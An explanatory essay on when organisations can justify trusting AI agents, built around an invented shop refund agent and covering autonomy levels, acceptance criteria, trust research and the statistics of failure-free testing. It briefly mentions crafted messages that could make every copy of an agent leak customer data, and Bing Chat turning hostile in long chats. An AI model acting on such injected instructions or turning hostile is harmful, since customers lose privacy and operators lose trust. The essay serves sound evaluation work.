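# Trusting autonomous AI systems: grounds for trust and criteria for putting them into production

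## What does it mean to trust an autonomous AI system?

An autonomous AI system, commonly called an AI agent, is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records, write software and pay out money, so an agent's mistakes can cost people money or expose their data. Researchers who study trust in these systems ask when people have good grounds to depend on them. The practical question is what evidence an organisation should require before it lets an agent do real work.

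Use of agents is growing, mostly in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. The figures are self-reported and don't show whether staff approve what the agents do.

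### An example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop wants an agent to handle its refund requests. The shop receives 1,000 requests a day and grants about 300, with an average refund of $40, so it pays out roughly $12,000 a day. The agent may pay up to $200 per request. An ordinary error, such as refunding the wrong amount, costs the shop $30. A serious error, in which one customer sees another's data, costs $5,000.

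| Invented figures | Human clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors ($30 each) | 3% of requests, or 30 a day | 2% of requests, or 20 a day |
| Serious errors ($5,000 each) | 1 in 10,000 requests, or one every ten days | Unknown |

The agent makes fewer ordinary errors than the clerks, but nobody has yet seen enough of its work to know how often it leaks data. A single leak costs as much as about 167 ordinary errors.

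### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI model plus the software tools through which it can act. The model behind the shop's agent can issue a refund because it is connected to the payment system; without tools, it could only write text about one. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, similarly defines agents as systems that can take in information and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal", typically using at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools. The guidance uses "super intelligence" where most people write "AI". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal bodies to use the new term in official communications, so it doesn't indicate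 how capable a given system is.

A *deployment* is one agent in a particular setup, including its model version, tools, permissions, environment, purpose and accountable owner. The refund agent, with its access to the order database and its authority to pay refunds of up to $200, is one deployment. The same product installed in the shop's warehouse to reorder stock is a second deployment. *Production* means use on real work with real effects. An agent processing last month's saved requests is still in testing. It enters production when it starts paying current customers.

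*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that a system will do its task. A manager who sends the night clerks home because the agent will deal with the queue is relying on it. *Trust* is the willingness to depend on another whose failure could do harm. The manager trusts the agent if she is willing to let it pay customers while knowing that the shop will bear the cost of its mistakes. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be an object of trust at all, or only of reliance.)

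People can rely on a system without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery, treats trust as an attitude that influences the intention to rely on a system, and reliance as a behaviour. Whether an operator relies on the system also depends on factors such as workload, time and her confidence in her own skill. A clerk might trust the refund agent but process a request by hand because handing it over takes longer. Another might distrust the agent but use it because 200 people are waiting. Adoption figures like McKinsey's therefore measure reliance and can't show whether trust is well founded.

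Lee and See also quote what they describe as the most widely used definition of trust, given by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995. Trust, on this definition, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The last condition fits agents well, since an agent saves little labour if someone has to watch every step.

*Trustworthiness* consists of the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that make trust in it justified. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes three conditions:

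1. When people employ the system correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it dependably do employ it correctly.

The last of these is easy to forget. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. Even if every component worked as designed, the car would not be trustworthy, because people are bad at reacting suddenly after long periods of inactivity. The shop could make the same kind of mistake by giving clerks a cluttered handover screen on which they keep opening the wrong customer's file.

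Tate distinguishes being trustworthy from being *assured*. A system is assured when the authorities deciding on its use have enough justified confidence to authorise it in a specified context. How much confidence is enough depends on who has to be convinced and what is at stake. The refund agent might already be trustworthy, but it isn't assured, because the shop has no evidence on data leaks. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support.

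### Calibrated trust

Lee and See use *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the system's capability, leads to misuse, in which people rely on the system where it fails. Too little trust leads to disuse, and people forgo help they could have had.

They give examples of both. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

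The shop can roughly estimate the cost of trusting the agent too little or too much. If it distrusts the agent and keeps the clerks, but the agent would have leaked no more data than they do, the shop loses $300 a day to ten avoidable ordinary errors, leaving wages aside. If it trusts the agent and gets one leak that the clerks would not have caused, it loses $5,000, or nearly 17 days of the savings from using the agent. A manager can easily miss the loss from distrust because it is small and occurs every day, whereas a leak is a larger and more visible loss.

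Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See distinguish *resolution*, how much differences in capability show up as differences in trust, from *specificity*, how far trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. A clerk who has watched the agent settle a hundred lost-parcel claims has reason to trust it with lost parcels, but she has learned much less about how it handles disputed gift cards. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, some of what she learned may no longer hold.

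Calibrating trust is harder for autonomous AI systems than for older machinery. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with good calibration as the diagonal line, so placing a system on their chart requires knowing its capability. The shop knows how often its refund agent makes one kind of error, but not how often it makes the other, more expensive kind. Until the shop finds out, nobody can tell how much to trust the agent.

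### Why the deployment is the thing to trust

Whether a model is trustworthy has no single answer, because the harm it can do depends on what its owner has connected it to. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, therefore treats the deployment, rather than the model, as the unit to assess. It identifies a deployment by, at minimum, the model and version, the surrounding software and its policy settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and the time at which that configuration was in force. The draft calls an agent in an isolated test environment with read-only credentials "a different risk object" from the same product with production credentials.

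Suppose two versions of the refund agent use the same model. The read-only version looks up the order and recommends a decision, but a clerk makes the payment and has a chance to notice bad advice. The other version can make payments itself. If it went wrong and paid the full $200 on every request, it would give away $200,000 in a day instead of the usual $12,000. A score for the model alone would not reflect this difference.

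Read-only access protects the shop's money much better than it protects customers' privacy. An agent can make the $5,000 error without permission to make payments, simply by reading the wrong record and putting its contents into a reply. Hsu and colleagues record the sensitivity of the data an agent can reach separately from the actions it can take, because access to sensitive data can make even a read-only deployment risky.

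The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, also argues that the same agent can carry very different risks depending on whether it can send messages outside the company, modify records, export data or trigger payments. The guide distinguishes *autonomy*, the degree to which an agent determines how to pursue an objective without real-time human direction, from *authority*, the set of permissions it holds. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a research tool might decide for itself how to search a library but have no permission to change anything in it.

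The model still matters, because a company may run dozens of agents on one model, and the World Economic Forum warns that a single weakness in it can spread to all of them at once. Hsu and colleagues accept that vendors' test results can reduce the evidence needed about a particular deployment, but never replace it.

The unit being assessed can also be harder to define when a company has many agents. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. Where staff create and change agents that quickly, someone also has to assess the shared platform, including the limits it places on every agent built there.

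### Levels of autonomy

A shop that uses an agent must decide how much the agent does before a person steps in. Hsu and colleagues define five levels for this in their Agent Reliability Profile, a proposed standard record of what an agent may do and how well the evidence supports it. They adapted the levels partly from the scale engineers use for automated driving. Each level specifies the agent's role and the fallback when the agent cannot continue. The shop examples below are additions to their scheme.

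| Level | What the agent does | Who takes over | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Only suggests | Reads and advises, with no power to act | Nobody has to: a person is doing the task | The agent recommends a refund; a clerk decides and pays |
| 1. Assists with single actions | Performs one action at a time on a person's command | The person, who is in control throughout | A clerk asks for a draft reply, edits it and sends it |
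| 2. Acts with approval | Works through several steps and pauses before each material one | The person, who follows the work continuously | The agent checks the claim and prepares the refund; a clerk approves before money moves |
| 3. Acts and asks for help | Handles the whole task, and asks when uncertain or when a set trigger occurs | A person, after the system requests a handover | The agent pays clear claims and passes doubtful ones to a clerk |
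| 4. Acts alone within fixed limits | Works with no approval at the time; software blocks anything outside the limits | The system itself, by moving into a tested safe state; a person hears afterwards | The agent pays up to $200 unwatched; after a fault it stops paying and holds the queue |

Hsu and colleagues add an "unprofiled" status for any deployment whose limits, fallback or permitted actions are unspecified, and they treat that status as a defect to fix.

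The level depends on what happens in practice. If the shop configures the agent for level 2 but its clerks click "approve" without reading, Hsu and colleagues would place the deployment at level 3.

A higher level in the table does not necessarily mean more danger. Safety at level 3 depends heavily on the handover, when a clerk who has been doing something else must pick up a half-finished case and understand it quickly. Hsu and colleagues argue that a level 4 deployment with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a level 3 deployment whose human fallback is unreliable. Risk also depends on what the agent can do. On that measure alone, they rate a fully autonomous read-only agent as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

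### What an acceptance criterion contains

An *acceptance criterion* is a condition that a deployment must meet before anyone may use it, and that the organisation sets before seeing the results. "The agent must be safe with customer data" is too vague to be one, because no test result could show whether the agent meets it. A usable criterion specifies what to measure, the threshold, the conditions, the evidence, who approves the deployment, and when that approval expires.

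For data leaks, the shop could measure the share of requests in which one customer sees another's data. It might set the threshold at the clerks' own rate, 1 in 10,000. The conditions would be this model version, these tools, the $200 limit and the shop's normal mix of requests, so that nobody could later apply a result from simple English-language claims to everything else. As evidence, the shop would require enough tests of that exact configuration to tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, with logs that let someone else check the count. A named person, perhaps the head of customer service, would sign the approval, which would lapse on a set date, or earlier if anyone changed the model, the tools or the permissions.

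The World Economic Forum's guide includes similar elements in its authorisation record. It calls for test thresholds that depend on risk, evidence tied to a specific version of the system, and signatures from the deployment owner and the person accountable for the risk. It also requires a review schedule and a list of events that trigger a new authorisation.

Hsu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may read code, run tests and propose changes, but may not merge those changes into the main code or release them. During testing, it must attempt no catastrophic action, and it must recognise requests outside its assessed work at a rate above a "mandatory threshold". The claim expires after one month, or on any material change to the model, the tools or the controls. The example doesn't give a number for the threshold, so two companies could apply the same criterion and approve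 very different agents.

The ban on catastrophic actions is a *floor*, a criterion that a system must meet no matter how good its average performance is. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a deployment that fails a safety floor gets no Profile, however high its average score. If the shop makes its leak criterion a floor, the agent's better record on ordinary errors cannot make up for a worse record on leaks. A shop that only added up costs would accept some extra leaks in return for ten fewer ordinary errors a day.

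## Do the reasons for trusting a person apply to an AI system?

The shop doesn't know how often its AI refund agent will leak customers' data, or how often a new clerk will. If clerks average one serious error, such as a leak, in 10,000 requests and each handles 50 requests a day, a new clerk would work for about 200 days per error, much longer than a typical trial period. The shop hires her anyway because it has seen her qualifications, called her last employer, and assumes she wants to keep her job. Whether reasons like these also apply to an agent depends on why they are evidence about a person.

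### What trust rests on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) reduces the many factors in earlier research on trust at work to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the trusted person seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any personal profit. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

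A person can have some of these qualities and lack others. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor with outstanding ability and a reputation for integrity might still use the employee's confession of a mistake for the company's benefit if she has no particular attachment to him. A mentor who means well but doesn't understand the company could damage his career. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, employees can predict that he will punish them too, so they don't want to tell him.

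Lee and See describe the corresponding grounds for trust in automation as performance, process and purpose.

| Trust in a person (Mayer and colleagues) | Trust in automation (Lee and See) | What the shop might ask about its agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, now and in the past | How many refunds does it get right? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Does it check the order, or go by how upset the customer sounds? |
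| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people use it for that | Did the vendor build it to settle claims fairly, or to close them quickly? |

The match is weakest in the last row. Lee and See point out that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, but automation has no intentions of its own. They suggest that it embodies its designers' intentions instead. Their suggestion works well for a factory controller whose engineers wrote every rule. But developers train an AI model rather than writing out its behaviour, so a vendor's good intentions are weaker evidence of what its agent will do.

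Trust in automation can develop in the opposite order to trust between people, which often begins with observed performance and only later becomes faith in someone's motives. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of a system's purpose started with faith in the system and learned how predictable it was afterwards. A vendor's brochure could likewise lead a buyer to trust a system before seeing how it performs.

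### Examinations and licences

An exam tests a small part of what a job requires. If an applicant correctly answers 40 questions about refund rules, the shop infers that she can handle thousands of cases the questions didn't cover. This inference is usually right because human abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have long found that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. Someone who can explain consumer law in writing can almost certainly read the date on a receipt, so examiners don't test for that.

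The inference has limits even for people. Mayer and colleagues note that a company may trust a technically strong employee with analysis but not with a call to an important customer. These limits are harder to guess for an AI model. Stronger models tend to improve on many tests at once, so an exam pass is some evidence of other skills. But a model may acquire skills people find hard before ones they find easy. It might pass a written exam on consumer law and still confuse two orders that a customer placed a minute apart. Its training data may also have included the exam questions or close variants of them. The shop would have to test order-matching directly, along with other skills it would take for granted in a clerk.

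A licence gives people more reason for trust than an exam result alone. According to research cited by Lee and See, people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. An AI agent could also have a certificate, but it would be comparable to an engineer's licence only if it covered the work in question and someone could withdraw it.

### Track record

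A reference from a clerk's last employer is useful because the same person will do the new job. Her habits may change, but rarely overnight. An agent's record can be even better evidence as long as the deployment stays the same, because software doesn't get tired or distracted.

A vendor can break that continuity with one update. Suppose the refund agent has processed 30,000 requests in a month without a leak, when the clerks would have leaked about three times. If the vendor then replaces the model, that record is evidence about a system that no longer handles refunds, even if the product's name and screen stay the same. The new version may be better on average but no longer do something useful that the old one did, such as asking for an order number before opening a customer's file. This is a good reason to let an approval lapse when the model changes, as Hsu and colleagues propose.

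The old version's record is still some evidence about the new one, because the same company probably built both with similar methods. But this is trust based on membership of a category, which Lee and See warn can be fragile, especially when conditions stop being normal. The shop could learn more by running the new version on last month's saved requests and examining each case where the two versions disagree.

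### Fear of sanction

A clerk who steals refund money risks dismissal, a lawsuit and prosecution, so a manager can predict that a clerk will behave honestly without knowing much about her character. Mayer and colleagues wouldn't call this trust. They argue that the person depending on her is hardly vulnerable if strong controls punish any misconduct. They also quote the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who warned that coercion may secure cooperation in specific acts but make betrayal more likely in others.

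The threat of punishment works on people because they have something to lose. An agent has no wages or liberty at stake. Developers can penalise bad outputs during training, which does change how a model behaves, but this is closer to teaching than to deterrence. A shop can also switch off its agent after a leak, but it has little reason to assume that this threat will make the agent careful beforehand, the way the threat of dismissal might make a clerk careful.

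Penalties can still influence the companies involved. A vendor that must pay for each leak has a reason to look for leaks before it sells the product.

### Shared common sense

No refund policy covers every case. A clerk told to refund customers for late parcels won't pay the same customer five times for one parcel. She will also be suspicious of a complaint that ends with instructions for the refund department. Her manager can leave these points out of the policy because they share many assumptions about how people behave.

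Language models learn a lot of this background from text and may handle both cases well, but the manager will have trouble predicting the exceptions. She can judge what a new clerk will know by asking herself what any sensible person would know, but that question is a poor guide to what she needs to test in an agent.

Fluent writing can make an AI system seem more trustworthy than it is. Lee and See suggest that people may use a computer's manners to judge what kind of thing it is, and so form mistaken expectations of what it can do. For example, if an agent apologises politely for a lost parcel, people may assume it also knows not to give out a stranger's address. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, reports that people judge each other's competence and character from minimal cues and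 judge AI systems in the same way.

### Answering for one's acts

When a refund goes wrong, a manager can ask the clerk why, and may learn that the policy was unclear or that the clerk never read it. The clerk can also accept blame and try to put things right. Knowing that she may have to explain herself gives her a reason to be careful.

An agent can explain its actions on request, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe what led to the payment. A log of the records it opened and the actions it took is better evidence. Even a perfect log doesn't make the agent accountable, because the agent can't compensate a customer or lose its reputation. Somebody at the shop or the vendor has to answer for the error.

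Those people may not feel responsible. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system helped them. The shop would have a similar problem if its head of customer service signed the agent's approval and then blamed the software for every error.

### Shared faults across copies

The shop's 20 clerks can each handle 50 requests a day, or 1,000 in total. They have different weaknesses, so a mistake that one clerk makes is usually not one they all make. Twenty copies of one agent would all have the same weaknesses.

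Suppose 2% of requests involve gift cards, and the agent gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 2%, or 20 errors a day, as in the shop's figures. If a holiday promotion then raises gift cards to 30% of requests, the agent makes 300 errors a day, and the daily cost rises from $600 to $9,000. If only one of the 20 clerks had misunderstood the gift-card rules, the same promotion would produce about 15 gift-card errors a day, costing $450.

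Shared faults also weaken double-checking. Let *p* be the error rate of each of two checkers and *r* the correlation between their errors. The chance that both get a request wrong is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If two clerks err independently, *r* is 0, and both get a request wrong 0.09% of the time, or about once a day. For two copies of the agent, each with a 2% error rate, the result depends heavily on the correlation:

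| Correlation between the copies' errors | Requests both get wrong | Errors left per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | About 10 |
| 1 (identical) | 2% | 20 |

In the last case, the second copy catches nothing. Real cases will usually fall in between. Language models typically generate text partly at random, so a second copy may catch a chance slip by the first, but it is unlikely to catch an error when both copies misinterpret the same rule. Clerks aren't fully independent either, since they read the same manual and may have had the same trainer. A checker built on another company's model should help, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

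Someone could find a message that makes the agent leak a stranger's order. A fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, but this message might work on every copy of the agent, and the sender could repeat it until the shop noticed. A hundred leaks would cost $500,000.

### What is easier to learn about an agent than about a clerk

The comparison doesn't run entirely against the agent. The shop can give it 10,000 saved requests before it meets a customer, which would take one clerk 200 working days. It can also repeat a test in ways that don't work with people. A clerk who has seen through a fraudulent email will recognise the next version of it. If the agent keeps no memory between tests, the shop can try the same fraud a thousand times with different wording and count how often it succeeds. (How many such tests are enough is a statistical question that depends on how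 rare the failure is.)

The shop can log every record the agent opens, whereas most of a clerk's work leaves little trace beyond the final decision. It can also copy the agent exactly, so when requests double in December, it can add copies with the same track record instead of hiring 20 temporary clerks it knows very little about. Repairs spread as easily as faults do. Once the developers fix the gift-card problem, every copy has the fix, whereas the shop would have to retrain each clerk, and some might forget.

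If an update makes the agent worse, the shop may be able to restore the previous version, provided the vendor still offers it. It can't do that with an employee. But restoring the software doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. The shop might recover a mistaken payment, but if the agent has given a customer someone else's address, the shop can't take that back.

The agent has an advantage mainly on performance, the ground for trust that an organisation can measure. Exams, sanctions and common sense are most useful in situations managers never thought to test, and there managers have less reason to trust an agent than a person.

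### Can anyone trust a machine?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Ryan accepts that an AI system can meet three common conditions for trust: people can have confidence in it, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its actions. His objection concerns betrayal and motive.

Philosophers disagree about what motive, if any, trust requires. On affective accounts, the trusted person acts from goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Ryan argues that an AI system can't be moved in this way because it has no feelings. On normative accounts, the trusted person has a commitment to honour, and others can rightly blame her if she breaks it. Ryan argues that an AI system can't bear that kind of moral responsibility. Rational accounts ignore motive and treat trust as a prediction about behaviour. AI systems fit these accounts,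 but Ryan thinks the accounts describe reliance rather than trust.

One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on his behaviour without trusting him, so if he treated them badly, they would be disappointed but not betrayed. People are disappointed in a broken lift in the same way. On this view, a customer whose address the refund agent leaks can be disappointed in the agent, but only the people behind it could have betrayed her.

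Parts of Ryan's argument are out of date. He describes an AI system's emotional displays as pre-defined, programmed responses, but developers of current language models don't write the responses in advance. He also considers only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. Still, his conclusion depends on whether a system can feel anything or bear responsibility, and a wider range of skills doesn't settle either question. His dismissal of the rational account is the weaker part of his argument. Someone who counts well-founded prediction under risk as a form of trust can accept everything he says about machines and still reject his conclusion, so the dispute is partly about what the word "trust" means.

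One reply to Ryan is that people do treat AI systems as parties they trust. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that people can have a "quasi-trust" in machines because machines appear to them as social others. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI", but not "I trust the moon". This is good evidence about how people think, but as Everett and colleagues recognize, whether people are right to think this way is a separate question. Ryan can still call such trust misplaced. The finding still matters for the shop, because clerks who think of the agent as a colleague may expect it to have a colleague's common sense.

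Others reply that trust can rest on the people and institutions behind a system. Buechner and Tavani argue that people can trust a network containing both humans and artificial agents, such as an eBay auction. Ryan agrees that users can trust eBay and its employees, but says that users merely rely on the website. The two positions differ little in practice, since under either one the shop should test the agent and find out whether the vendor reports faults promptly and gives notice of updates. Trusting the vendor can't replace the tests, because an honest vendor may not know that its model leaks data.

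Ryan's concern about responsibility matters more in practice than his definition of trust. Some philosophers hold that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disown a crash because its self-driving software acted with some independence. He fears that calling the technology itself trustworthy makes it easier for companies to excuse themselves this way. Everett and colleagues report a related criticism, that companies can use the label "trustworthy AI" to appear responsible while avoiding real obligations.

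### How people react when a machine makes a mistake

People can become much less willing to use a machine once they see it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used data from real students' applications to predict how well those students had done. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. In the first stage, one group saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students and how those students had done. A second group made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither.

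Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. But people who had seen it perform, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so overconfidence in one's own judgement can't fully explain it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

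Other experiments show that people don't start out hostile to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making numerical estimates about an image and forecasting which songs would become popular. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

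These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants were more willing to choose the model if they hadn't seen it err. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined data that others had taken as evidence that patients always prefer a human medical provider. Patients preferred the human when the human and the AI had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew that it had performed better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three further studies that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The shop's clerks might likewise accept the agent if they could adjust its proposed refunds, though this wouldn't necessarily make the refunds more accurate.

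What people say about trust can differ from what they do. Lee and See describe research in which people said they preferred automated aids but were more likely to neglect them than human ones. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants instead said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from people, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after receiving either. They also cite a survey of 48,340 people in which almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall, and respondents trusted AI more in healthcare than in human resources. Surveying the shop's clerks would therefore be a poor way to predict how they will use the agent, and a worse way to find out whether it works.

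Everett and colleagues report that trust in an AI system falls quickly when people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks that seem easy. This reaction is often sensible with a human worker, since someone who fails at easy work will probably fail at hard work too. It is less reliable with an agent whose abilities are uneven, which may misread dates but still be good at spotting fraud or handling difficult disputes. Success at hard tasks is likewise weaker evidence that such an agent will do easy ones well.

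It can nevertheless be reasonable to react more strongly to an agent's error than to a clerk's. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants lost money by dropping the model with the better forecasting record. The shop has no such record for its agent on data leaks. If a clerk leaks a customer's data, the manager learns mostly about that clerk, whereas a leak by the agent may mean that every copy has the same fault, so the shop should stop all of them until someone finds the cause. If the fault turned out to be rare and easy to fix, going back to clerks permanently would be harder to justify.

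## How much testing shows that an agent is reliable?

Before the refund agent takes over from the clerks, the shop wants evidence that the agent leaks customers' data no more often than the clerks do, which is about once in 10,000 requests. An agent that leaks data ten times as often would probably still handle 500 requests without a leak, so a short demonstration proves very little.

### What a run without failures proves

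Suppose the agent leaks data on a fraction *p* of requests, and each request is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* requests without a leak is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A leak rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 clean requests in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 clean requests are hardly evidence against it. It would produce 3,000 clean requests only about 5% of the time. By convention, statisticians reject a rate with 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean run no more than 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the highest rate that a clean run leaves open:

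1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For more than about 30 trials this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote that every practising surgeon should know it, because one who has seen no complications may wrongly conclude that a technique is safe.

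To show that the agent's leak rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop therefore needs about 30,000 requests without a leak, which is a month's work. Ruling out a higher failure rate takes fewer tests. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

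A month without a leak is also hard for a good agent to achieve:

| Agent's true leak rate | Chance of no leak in 30,000 requests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 (same as the clerks) | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |

An agent that leaks half as often as the clerks would fail this test more than three times out of four. The shop could allow for some bad luck by accepting one leak, but it would then need about 47,400 requests for the same confidence. It has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 requests but extends the test to 47,400 after seeing a leak, its chance of approving an agent that is no better than the clerks rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

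The probability that an agent that passes is good also depends on what the shop knew beforehand, so the 95% figure isn't that probability. Suppose every agent on the market leaks either once in 1,000 requests or once in 100,000, and the shop's agent has handled 3,000 without a leak. The chance that it has the higher leak rate is now about 5% if half the agents on the market do, but 32% if nine in ten do.

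The upper bound is also a poor forecast of cost. After 15,000 requests without a leak, the bound is 2 leaks in 10,000, which would cost $1,000 a day. The clerks' leaks cost $500 a day, and the agent saves only $300 a day on ordinary errors, so a manager who used the bound as her forecast would keep the clerks. But if she had started by treating every possible leak rate as equally likely, her expected leak rate would now be about 1 in 15,000, or $333 a day. Another common starting assumption, also meant to be neutral, would give half that. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such assumptions can conflict and that deliberately cautious estimates can backfire in later decisions. They recommend using all the information available, which for the shop might include the record of the vendor's previous version.

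### When 30,000 tests are worth less

The calculation assumes independent trials. The shop might have only 1,000 saved requests and run each 30 times. If leaks happen at random, this gives it 30,000 independent trials. But if a leak depends on something in the request, such as two customers with the same name, repetition adds little. The shop then has about 1,000 trials, which show only that the leak rate is below 3 in 1,000, or 30 times the clerks' rate. The shop can get some idea of which case is closer to the truth by checking whether the agent's ordinary errors recur when a request is repeated.

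The tests also have to resemble the agent's actual work. If 2% of requests involve gift cards, a test of 30,000 requests includes only 600 of them, and 600 trials without a leak can't rule out a leak rate of 1 in 200. If that is the true rate and the holiday promotion raises gift cards to 30% of requests, gift card requests alone would cause about 1.5 data leaks a day, costing $7,500 a day. Fraudsters are a harder problem because they look for the requests most likely to make the agent fail. You can learn little about that risk from a random sample of past customers.

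Testing also counts only the leaks that someone notices. If the shop's reviewers catch only half of all leaks, 30,000 requests with no detected leak show only that the leak rate is below 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit the shop wanted.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why these problems are worse for AI agents than for most machines. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a specified operating environment. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents currently lack all three, since an agent may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The shop, however, can define a data leak, count last year's requests by type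 and limit its agent to a fixed set of tools, so the 3/*n* rule gives it a more meaningful answer than it would give the developer of a general-purpose assistant.

### How errors build up over a task

A refund can involve many steps, such as finding the order, checking the delivery date, applying the policy and making the payment. If each step succeeds with probability *s* and any failed step makes the refund fail, the chance of completing a refund with *k* steps is *s*ᵏ.

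| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The refund agent gets 98% of requests right. If a typical request takes 20 steps, each step must succeed about 99.9% of the time. An agent advertised as 99% accurate at looking up orders could therefore get nearly one refund in five wrong.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An agent that corrects half its errors would complete 20 steps about 90% of the time instead of 82%. The completion rate is also higher if errors cluster in a few difficult requests, because more of the other requests then finish without an error.

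An agent can also get worse as a task goes on. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which invented facts and sometimes became hostile in long conversations, until Microsoft limited their length. The shop has to test whole requests, because it can't learn about recovery or deterioration by testing steps one at a time.

### Why an average success rate is not enough

Two agents can both have an average success rate of 90% and fail in different ways. Suppose each attempts the same ten tasks many times. Agent A succeeds on each task 90% of the time, while Agent B always succeeds on nine of the tasks and always fails on the tenth.

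Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a measure called outcome consistency. If *p*ₜ is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed and *T* is the number of tasks, the score is

(1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)².

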